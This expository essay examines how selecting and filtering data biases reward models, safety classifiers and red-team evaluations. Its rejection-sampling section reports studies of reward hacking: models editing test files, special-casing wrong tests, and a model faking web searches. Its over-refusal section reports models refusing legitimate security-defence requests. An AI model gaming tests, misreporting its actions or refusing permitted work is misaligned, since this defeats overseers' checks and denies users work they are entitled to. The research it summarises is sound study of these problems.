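The same algebra works for any probability, and agreement among k annotators multiplies the log-odds by k. Since these log-odds are differences in reward, the unanimous pairs fit a reward model with every reward tripled, which ranks all answers as before. The best policy is then proportional to

π₀(a | q) · exp(3r(q, a)/β) = π₀(a | q) · exp(r(q, a)/(β/3)).

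Training on the filtered data produces the same policy as training on the unfiltered data with β cut to a third. With β = 0.5, the true preference multiplies the odds of A over B by 5.4, and the filtered preference multiplies them by 161. A model that gave each answer half the time before training would give A 84% of the time without the filter and 99.4% of the time with it.

A developer who chooses β by inspecting the trained models may compensate for the tripled reward without noticing. The tripling matters more if the developer fixes β in advance or adds the reward to others at fixed weights, because the filtered reward then counts three times as much as intended.

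Majority voting has a milder effect. With three annotators, A wins the majority vote 78% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1.5 times too large. This factor approaches 2 for very one-sided pairs.

Filtering for unanimity also changes the mix of pairs. It keeps 25% of the pairs on which annotators are evenly split and 73% of those on which they split 90 to 10. A reward model too simple to fit every comparison will then fit the easy ones best.

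### Ties and close calls

Annotators who rate the strength of their preferences can call two answers about the same, or one only slightly better. To see what dropping these verdicts does, suppose an annotator senses the true reward gap plus a random error of the kind that Bradley–Terry assumes, and calls the pair close if the perceived gap is less than 1 in either direction. For the pair above, dropping close calls removes 40% of the verdicts and raises A's share of the rest from 70% to 77%. With a true gap g and a cut-off t, the odds among the remaining verdicts are

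(1 + exp(t + g)) / (1 + exp(t − g)).

A cut-off of zero gives the true odds, exp(g), and a very high cut-off gives almost exp(2g). Dropping close comparisons can therefore at most double the log-odds, and it also preserves the ranking.

Filtering out ties discards information. If annotators rate most pairs that differ only in tone "about the same", dropping those pairs removes the best evidence that tone doesn't matter. The reward model then has to infer the value of tone from pairs that also differ in other ways.

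Curators drop comparisons between options of similar quality because people judge them inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days. They chose the same option in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. With so few comparisons, however, the difference could easily be chance.

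Even if the 58.6% figure is accurate, slight preferences are still useful. Someone who prefers answer A with probability 0.7 each time would choose the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), yet enough such judgments would show clearly which answer is better.

### When the disagreement is about values

The tripling depends on all three annotators having the same probability of choosing A. In general, the log-odds among unanimous pairs are the sum of the three annotators' own log-odds, so shared preferences add up and opposite preferences offset each other.

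Suppose a panel of two annotators from group X and one from group Y labels 1,000 pairs. The groups agree on 800 pairs and have opposite preferences on the other 200. Each annotator picks the answer their group prefers 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake the rest of the time. In the table, A is the answer that group X prefers.

| | Pairs | Unanimous pairs | A's share of all verdicts | A's share of unanimous pairs |
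|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 800 | 584 | 90% | 99.9% |
| Groups differ | 200 | 18 | 63% | 90% |

The filter cuts contested questions from 20% of the data to 3%. Each of the 18 contested pairs that remain passed the filter only because at least one annotator made a mistake. If the developer instead drew each panel at random from a population that was two-thirds X, about 30% of the contested pairs would remain, and the annotators would prefer A in 84% of them.

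Here the filter removes nearly all the information in the data about the questions that divide the groups, whereas it would mostly just shrink the dataset if all the disagreement were carelessness. The reward model still has to score answers to the questions that divide the groups, and it will extrapolate from questions on which everyone agreed.

Three verdicts on a pair are too few to tell which kind of disagreement is present. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating one pair's probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence can take 97 judgements. A curator who knows which annotator gave each verdict can learn more by checking whether the same people disagree across many pairs.

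Real disagreement between raters seems to have mixed sources. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But these traits, together with psychological ones, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

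Even filtering by majority vote alone can disadvantage a small group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong about a hostile statement if the people it targets are a minority of the annotators.

### Filters that find bad labels

Agreement filters tend to select better labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three AI judges to label pairs and kept those on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 retained pairs and 50 discarded ones, and reached a consensus on 62% of the retained pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. When they did, the AI label matched theirs 77% of the time for retained pairs and 58% for discarded ones, though this comparison covers only 31 retained and 19 discarded pairs.

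A filter can also correct labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a pair if two reward models agreed with its label, and reversed the label if both disagreed. People endorsed 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With a weaker reward model alone, the figures were 69% and 57%, so many of the reversals would have introduced errors. The method works if the filter is more reliable than the labels, which a developer can check on a sample of human judgements.

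Without such a check, it's hard to tell a bad label from a judgement that models don't share. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. After training, the model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy labels. They also suggest that the two models share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from the annotators'. If so, a filter based on the models' agreement would remove those differences along with the noise.

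Lin and colleagues filter pairs by margin, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. They argue that clear pairs give more accurate training signals because a dataset usually records one verdict per pair. If the recorded winner would win with probability p, and the model gives it probability σ, the loss from that verdict differs from the ideal loss by (1 − p) · log(σ/(1 − σ)). This difference is small for clear pairs, where p is close to 1. The argument concerns noise, and the errors from fairly drawn verdicts would also average out over enough close pairs.

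To test the method, they trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to compute the margins, and trained new reward models on the pairs with large margins. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, compared with less than 40% among the fifth with the smallest. Language models trained with the new reward models also performed better, according to GPT-4.

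Lin and colleagues also report better "calibrated accuracy", but this is calculated from the size of the score gaps, so it would tend to rise even if the filter only stretched the rewards, as the unanimity filter does.

Margin filters can also remove pairs that could have corrected the first reward model. If that model overvalues length, it will give similar scores to a good short answer and a poor long one, because the differences in quality and length cancel. The filter then removes the pair because its margin is small. Results also depend on how one defines the margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) used two definitions to select the top 10% of pairs from the same datasets, and GPT-4 agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected under one definition than under the other.

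### Does the trained model improve?

Cleaner labels don't guarantee a better model. In their experiment with three annotators per pair, Nie and colleagues also compared reward models trained only on the unanimous pairs with models trained on all the verdicts, including contradictory ones. Their accuracy differed by less than one point, whether or not the test pairs had unanimous verdicts. This fits the derivation above, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. For the same reason, the result can't show whether the filter tripled the rewards.

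Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that the way they handled disagreement between raters made a large difference to models' behaviour. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts, with about three ratings per response. They handled disagreement in five ways, trained language models on each version of the data with direct preference optimisation, and measured how much the toxicity of the models' answers changed.

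| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed almost eliminated the benefit. But raters gave different scores on a five-point scale to 85% of the responses, so this filter left only about 260. The small dataset may explain much of the poor result.

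The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both leave at most one rating per response. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as keeping every rating. If one of three raters finds a response toxic, that rating changes the average but not the majority vote. The outcome measured was toxicity, though, and a less toxic model isn't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted overall.

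Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men, for example, rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. But raters also disagreed considerably with others of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation, so a filter that removed all disagreement would have removed both kinds.

Benchmark developers also filter by agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, discarded 15% of the samples because annotators couldn't agree on which output was better. As with Nie and colleagues' unanimous test pairs, a good score on the remaining samples is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges contested ones.

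### Removing raters

Curators sometimes exclude annotators who fail a test. This is fairly safe if the test has nothing to do with their opinions, such as an instruction to click a particular button. It is riskier to exclude people because they often disagree with the majority. In the example with two groups, and with most annotators coming from X, a member of X agrees with the usual majority verdict 90% of the time. A member of Y does so on 90% of the shared questions but only 10% of the contested ones, or 74% overall. A careless annotator could also score 74%. A curator who requires 80% would remove the careless annotators and all of group Y, and A's share of the verdicts on contested questions would rise from 63% to 90%. Scoring annotators only on questions with an agreed answer would keep group Y, since its members would then score 90%.

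Organised manipulation can make such exclusions even less accurate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. Its filter for unhelpful raters removed almost all the bad raters until there were too many of them, then stopped working. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest.

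Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts in the PluriHarms ratings by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance within random groups of that annotator's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 out of 100.

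Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different label from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effect of removing inconsistent annotators with the effect of removing consistent ones, which a curator would not want to do.

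The paper also describes filtering as shifting mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

Flipping 11% of labels is a substantial effect, but labels in PluriHarms are unusually easy to flip because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to have harm levels between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some labels.

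Excluding the less consistent annotators biases the labels towards strictness, because the more consistent ones gave higher harm ratings. The filter would therefore mainly remove lenient judgements. It probably wouldn't mainly remove one demographic group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency.

This would be an improvement if the lenient judgements were careless, but the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators would repeat their ratings. The prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so an annotator who carefully distinguished mild from serious requests about self-harm could count as inconsistent, while one who condemned them all would count as consistent.

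Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence that some ratings are meaningless. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, one annotator scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A curator loses little by dropping such ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

### Keeping the outputs that pass

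In rejection sampling, a developer generates many outputs, keeps those that pass a check, and trains a model on them. This also selects for any other trait that is more common among outputs that pass. The selection ratio for a trait is the pass rate of outputs that have it divided by the pass rate of outputs that don't. Red-teamers often do the reverse and keep the outputs that fail.

Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in 5% of its attempts, and tampering always works. On easy problems, where 80% of its honest attempts pass, 6% of the passing outputs involve tampering. On hard problems, where only 5% of its honest attempts pass, 51% of the passing outputs do. A developer who adds more examples of solved hard problems would therefore also add a higher share of cheating. The same calculation applies to harmless features, such as longer explanations, if they accompany success.

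*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when cheats get through filtering. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could write to both the solution file and the test file, so it could pass by changing either the problem or the test. The researchers could separately check whether the arithmetic was right.

OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 attempts, occasionally cheating when it couldn't find a solution. A filter kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, about 1.2% of which were cheats. The problem was that the filter accepted cheats as solutions. It removed too few attempts to have increased the proportion of cheating much.

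Khalifa and colleagues then trained smaller models on the filtered attempts and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Several others did too when they were first trained on the filtered attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated. On HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

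When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the first step, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, although the reward was just as easy to exploit. The model also solved more problems honestly than it did under any other remedy they tried. Filtering was very effective here because the check measured what the researchers wanted.

Checking the final answer correctly may still not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, describes an experiment with coding problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, a model had to write a special case for the incorrect one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it produced hacks 28% of the time.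 They then used an AI judge and manual checks to filter out the hacks, which left 146 examples.

Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. It then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every final answer in its training data was honest. When they kept the instruction during training, hacking decreased.

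The researchers attribute this result to the filter checking only the final answers, while the model also learned from the reasoning that led to them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. The filter may well have removed some of this reasoning, but much of it remained, and training without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted.

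Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, hacking was more common after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today, since the experiment depended on changing the prompt between generation and training. They agreed with commenters that training on the answers alone would be a valuable test of whether the reasoning caused the effect.

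## Red-team data kept because the model failed

Red-teamers, who may be people or AI models, mostly keep the attempts that made a model fail. They choose an area to probe, write a prompt, read the response and try again, so each prompt depends on how the model answered the last one. Payment can strengthen this dependence. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers $0.75 for every five questions they wrote, plus $0.15 for each question that a model got wrong, so a worker who fooled the model every time could double their pay. Several earlier projects had accepted only the questions that fooled a model. Developers also collect failures from ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test set built around cases that the company's existing models did not handle well.

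Teams often discard red-team attempts that the model handled correctly, including near misses. The remaining data is good evidence of which failures exist, but it can't show how often they occur in use. A classifier trained on it to recognize harmful requests may learn to recognize the red-teamers' habits instead.

### Finding failures and counting them

One dangerous answer proves that a model can give it, even if the searcher discarded many attempts that failed to elicit one. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because the search may have missed them.

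Red-team data alone can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed. If the team hands over only the successes, the failure rate in the data is 100%, as it would be for any model that failed at least once. If it hands over every attempt, the rate is 5%, but that is the rate for people trying to cause failures. If one user prompt in 2,000 resembles the team's prompts, and the model never fails on the others, the failure rate in ordinary use is 1 in 40,000. The 1-in-2,000 figure has to come from data on users, because it isn't in the team's log.

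*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of incidents by running 90 prompts about 100 times each and multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. This is reasonable if the queries resemble the 90 prompts. In the example above, applying the team's 5% failure rate to a million ordinary queries would predict 50,000 failures, when the true number is 25.

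A model's failure rate on one prompt, even when measured precisely, is a poor guide to its failure rate on other wordings of the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording harmful queries without changing their meaning shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A red-teamer who tries many wordings and keeps the one that made the model fail will tend to end up with a wording on which the model fails unusually often.

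### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Developers also use red-team prompts to train safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. Developers often add a similar number of harmless prompts from other sources. *SafeThinker* (2026), for example, trained its classifier on 4,950 harmful prompts and 6,000 harmless ones.

Suppose that exactly half of the training prompts are harmful, and that the classifier gives a new prompt a 90% probability of being harmful. In use, only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives for any number of classes. With two classes, it is easiest to write in odds:

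odds in use = reported odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in training).

The reported odds of harm are 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 999 in use, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the corrected probability is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. The training set contained nine harmful prompts with this score for every harmless one, but the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts is 999 times as high in use as in training.

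The selection ratio is 999 for every prompt, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change. An operator who wants to block only prompts that are more likely harmful than not can keep the classifier and raise the threshold from 50% to 99.9%. To choose that threshold, they need to know that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, which they could learn, for example, from a random audit of traffic.

A threshold that high requires very accurate scores, but classifiers are often over-confident, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out. If the classifier reports 99.9% when it should report 99%, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the correction leaves the error in log-odds unchanged but can make the error in probability much larger.

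A test set made up only of attacks can hide the resulting false alarms. *Baszta* (2026) tuned the thresholds of a Polish safety classifier on an adversarial benchmark that contained no safe text, so the benchmark could not show how much safe text the classifier would flag. After retuning on data that included safe text, the classifier flagged 5.5% of the safe examples. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, that rate would produce about 5,500 false alarms and at most 100 correct flags per 100,000 texts.

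Another option is to train on the natural mix. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier for Taiwan, 7.2% of the training data was unsafe. The classifier raised fewer false alarms than a version trained on balanced data, but missed slightly more unsafe prompts. Raising the balanced version's threshold would have much the same effect, although the classifier trained on the natural mix also ranked prompts slightly better.

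### Why adversarial search breaks the correction

The correction assumes that the distribution of features given the label is the same in training and in use, a condition stated in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025). This means harmful prompts can be rarer in use than in training, but the mix of different kinds of harmful prompt must stay the same, as must the mix of harmless ones.

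Developers who resample their own data at random within each class meet this condition. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the researchers resampled the training data to raise the share of harmful examples from 3.6% to 20%. If they sampled at random within each class, the odds of harm rose by a factor of 6.7 for every kind of example, and dividing the odds by 6.7 undoes the change.

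Red-teamers don't draw harmful prompts at random. Suppose a team concentrates on cybersecurity, so that 60% of its harmful prompts contain security vocabulary, compared with 10% of users' harmful prompts. In both training and use, 5% of harmless prompts contain such words. Half of the training prompts are harmful, compared with one in 1,000 prompts in use.

| Prompt | Probability of harm in training set | After correction | True probability in use |
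|---|---|---|---|
| With security vocabulary | 92% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Without it | 30% | 0.04% | 0.09% |

The correction makes prompts with security vocabulary look six times as dangerous as they are, and other prompts less than half as dangerous as they are. The selection ratio now differs between the two groups, at about 6,000 for prompts with security vocabulary and 440 for the others. The corrected probabilities still average about one in 1,000, so checking the overall rate would not reveal the problem.

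The harmless half of the set can cause a similar problem. If the harmful prompts come from a red team and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, a classifier can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets and classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Fomin measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

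The AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Balancing the classes and reweighting examples did not close the gap. Datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts also showed a large gap, so learning that a source is always malicious can't fully explain it.

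### Refusing the words rather than the request

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests can make the same mistake. A model may refuse to say where to shoot a good photo because "shoot" often appears in violent requests. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists several test sets for it, including XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts.

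In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, a relative risk of 2.72. These rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words.

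Claims of authorisation made the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students made such a claim, for example that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove these claims, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

Selection could explain both results. Attackers use security vocabulary and often falsely claim to be authorised, so a collection of successful attacks would contain far more of this vocabulary and these claims than ordinary traffic. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attacks. But they didn't examine or change any training data, and they leave open whether the refused prompts are close to harmful training examples.

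The 2.72 figure is also weaker evidence about vocabulary than it seems, because the two groups of prompts may contain different tasks. Campbell and colleagues call the groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted real prompts into them by keyword. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and none about log analysis. Security terms and authorisation claims together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57, while a numerical summary of the whole prompt reached 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to the general content of a request than to single words.

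*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence because the researchers changed the training data. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of prompts from a safety dataset and keep the rest. For example, a request for help stealing documents from a filing cabinet became a request for help retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of the harmless versions.

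Even when ordinary harmless requests carried 80% of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of the harmless look-alikes, and 45% of versions reworded to resemble the harmful prompts less. These refusals therefore can't be explained only by training on nothing but refusals, which might teach a model to refuse everything. The closer a harmless prompt was to the harmful training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

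Xue and colleagues then compared two sources of harmless training examples, about 22,000 general instructions and 248 examples based on the look-alikes.

| Llama 3 version | Before safety training | With general instructions | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses borderline harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Doesn't refuse harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

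Red-team sets leave out harmless prompts that share the wording of harmful ones. Adding such prompts reversed much of the damage with a small loss of safety, which is good evidence that the choice of training prompts can cause over-refusal. However, the model still refused most borderline prompts. The result for maths problems also suggests that some of the damage was a general habit of refusing, since such problems have little in common with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues tested only three small models, and developers of large ones use far more varied data.

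Changing the responses paired with the same prompts can also change how much a model over-refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama 3.1-8B on 256 harmful prompts along with ordinary instructions. The trained model complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the training responses to harmful prompts gave a stock refusal followed by a reason, and with 71% when they gave only the reason. Compliance with directly harmful requests stayed at 6% or below.

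In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses to prompts containing one particular word. Compliance with harmless prompts containing that word then fell, for example from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". With 50 test prompts per word, the drop for "kill" is three prompts. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can learn to refuse prompts containing a word that accompanied refusals in training. Selecting attacks creates the same kind of association whenever attackers use a word more often than other people do.

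Safety training doesn't have to cause severe over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with only 0.16% of the harmful ones.

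Developers may also accept some over-refusal deliberately. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had chosen a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model had greater cyber capabilities. It said the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. An outsider who saw only the refusals could not tell whether they came from such a decision or from a bias in the training data.

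### Harmless prompts near the boundary

The look-alikes are a reason to collect harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) projected a model's internal representations of prompts into two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly often lay near the boundary between them.

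Pan and colleagues used this to find more harmless prompts that models refuse. They generated harmful prompts in seven languages, had a model rewrite them as harmless ones, and identified some that several models refused. For each target model, they calculated the direction from the harmful prompts to these wrongly refused ones and kept the new prompts that lay furthest along it. A moderation step removed those that were still harmful. The resulting benchmark, MORBench, contains 8,400 prompts selected across several models.

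Choosing prompts that models are likely to refuse is an efficient way to find training examples, because many of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts lie close to ordinary harmless ones and models rarely refuse them. But because MORBench's prompts were chosen this way, a 30% refusal rate on MORBench would not mean that users get refusals 30% of the time. The selection could also make the models used in it look worse than others.

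### When the failures belong to an old model

A set of prompts collected from one model's failures reflects both that model's weaknesses and chance. Suppose an old model always fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts and fails 1% of the time on each of the others. A tester runs every prompt once and keeps the ones that produced failures, about 199 in total. A new model has the same failure rates but always fails on a different 100 prompts.

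| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on all 10,000 prompts | 199 (2%) | 199 (2%) |
| Failures on the 199 kept prompts, run again | 101 (51%) | 3 (1.5%) |

The two models are equally reliable, but the new one appears to have eliminated nearly all the failures. Even the old model would seem to have halved its failures if retested, because 99 of them were accidents that it rarely repeats.

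Real models share more weaknesses than these two, as Kaushik and colleagues' data show. Their crowdworkers tried to write questions that would fool BERT, a language model. BERT got none of the questions that had fooled it exactly right, because the researchers had selected them for its failures. RoBERTa, a related model with the same question-answering training, got 7% of them exactly right. On a random sample of questions from the same workers, BERT scored 30% and RoBERTa 29%. Most questions that were hard for BERT were also hard for RoBERTa, but the selected set still made BERT look worse than RoBERTa, even though they scored about the same on the random sample.

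Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether such failures make good training data. They randomly assigned some workers to write questions with no model to fool. To test BERT's failures, they built three training sets of 11,300 questions each and trained RoBERTa on each. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exactly correct.

| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions written with no model | SQuAD (separate dataset) |
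|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49% | 68% | 60% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 48% | 73% | 65% |
| Written with no model to fool | 43% | 74% | 66% |

Keeping only the successful questions raised scores on similar questions by about one point and lowered them on other questions by about five. The random sample, which included unsuccessful attempts, did clearly better than ordinary data on the adversarial questions and nearly as well on the rest. In this experiment, most of the loss came from discarding the failed attempts.

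One way to avoid outdated failures is to keep updating the model that people are trying to fool. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this over 20 rounds. Workers read a passage and wrote statements that followed from it or did not. One group had no model to fool, another worked against a fixed model, and a third worked against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

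For the first four rounds, data from the group without a model produced the most accurate models. By the end, data collected with the continually updated model produced the most accurate ones, which made 26% fewer errors than models trained on data from the group without a model. Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that passed a check of its label, whether or not it had fooled the model, so these results are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues. But the test covered only the ten passages used in training, and 20 rounds can more easily expose most of the model's weaknesses on so few passages.

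Developers of current chat models also replace their test sets as models improve. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its recent models were nearly perfect on the standard test for disallowed content and that it was moving to a harder one. Replacing the test helps developers find remaining problems, but makes it hard to tell from the scores whether failures in ordinary use have become rarer.

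### Forecasting failures from ordinary conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI of how well such sets predict a new model's behaviour. One predictor used "Challenging Prompts", which came from real traffic and had previously led models to misbehave. Another used a random sample of recent conversations. The researchers cut off each sampled conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and used an AI grader to check for misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

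They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. For the kinds that both methods covered, the random sample correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time. The Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both methods used real prompts, so the artificial style of many red-team prompts can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the Challenging Prompts, unlike the random sample, consisted of past failures.

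Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their forecasts before looking at the actual rates. The random sample gave better estimates than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. Overall, it did no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did do better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

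The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, instead of those of an earlier model, changed the estimates much less.

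The random sample was also not fully representative, because it left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Outside researchers usually have no access to such data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

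The main weakness of this method is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. Unlike a red team that keeps only successful attacks, they would know how much more likely each conversation was to enter the sample. But old conversations may never use a new model's new tools or abilities, so someone still has to search for failures involving them.

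## Examples chosen by someone who knows the answer

A teacher already knows what the learner should conclude and picks examples to help them get there, whereas red-teamers don't know in advance where a model will fail. People who write answers for a chatbot to imitate are in the teacher's position, and so is a user who puts three good examples into a prompt. Their choice of examples depends on what the learner is trying to infer, so distinctness fails and the choice is itself evidence. A learner who ignores the chooser's reasons wastes this evidence, though misjudging those reasons can be even worse.

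### Three multiples of ten

Suppose a program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner finds out that it accepts 20, 50 and 80. The program's rule might be "multiples of ten", which covers 10 numbers, or "even numbers", which covers 50. How strongly the examples favour the narrower rule depends on how they were chosen. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes two standard possibilities. In weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then reports whether the program accepts them. In strong sampling, someone draws at random from the numbers the program accepts.

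| | Probability under "multiples of ten" | Probability under "even numbers" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling | (1/10)³ | (1/50)³ | 125 to 1 |
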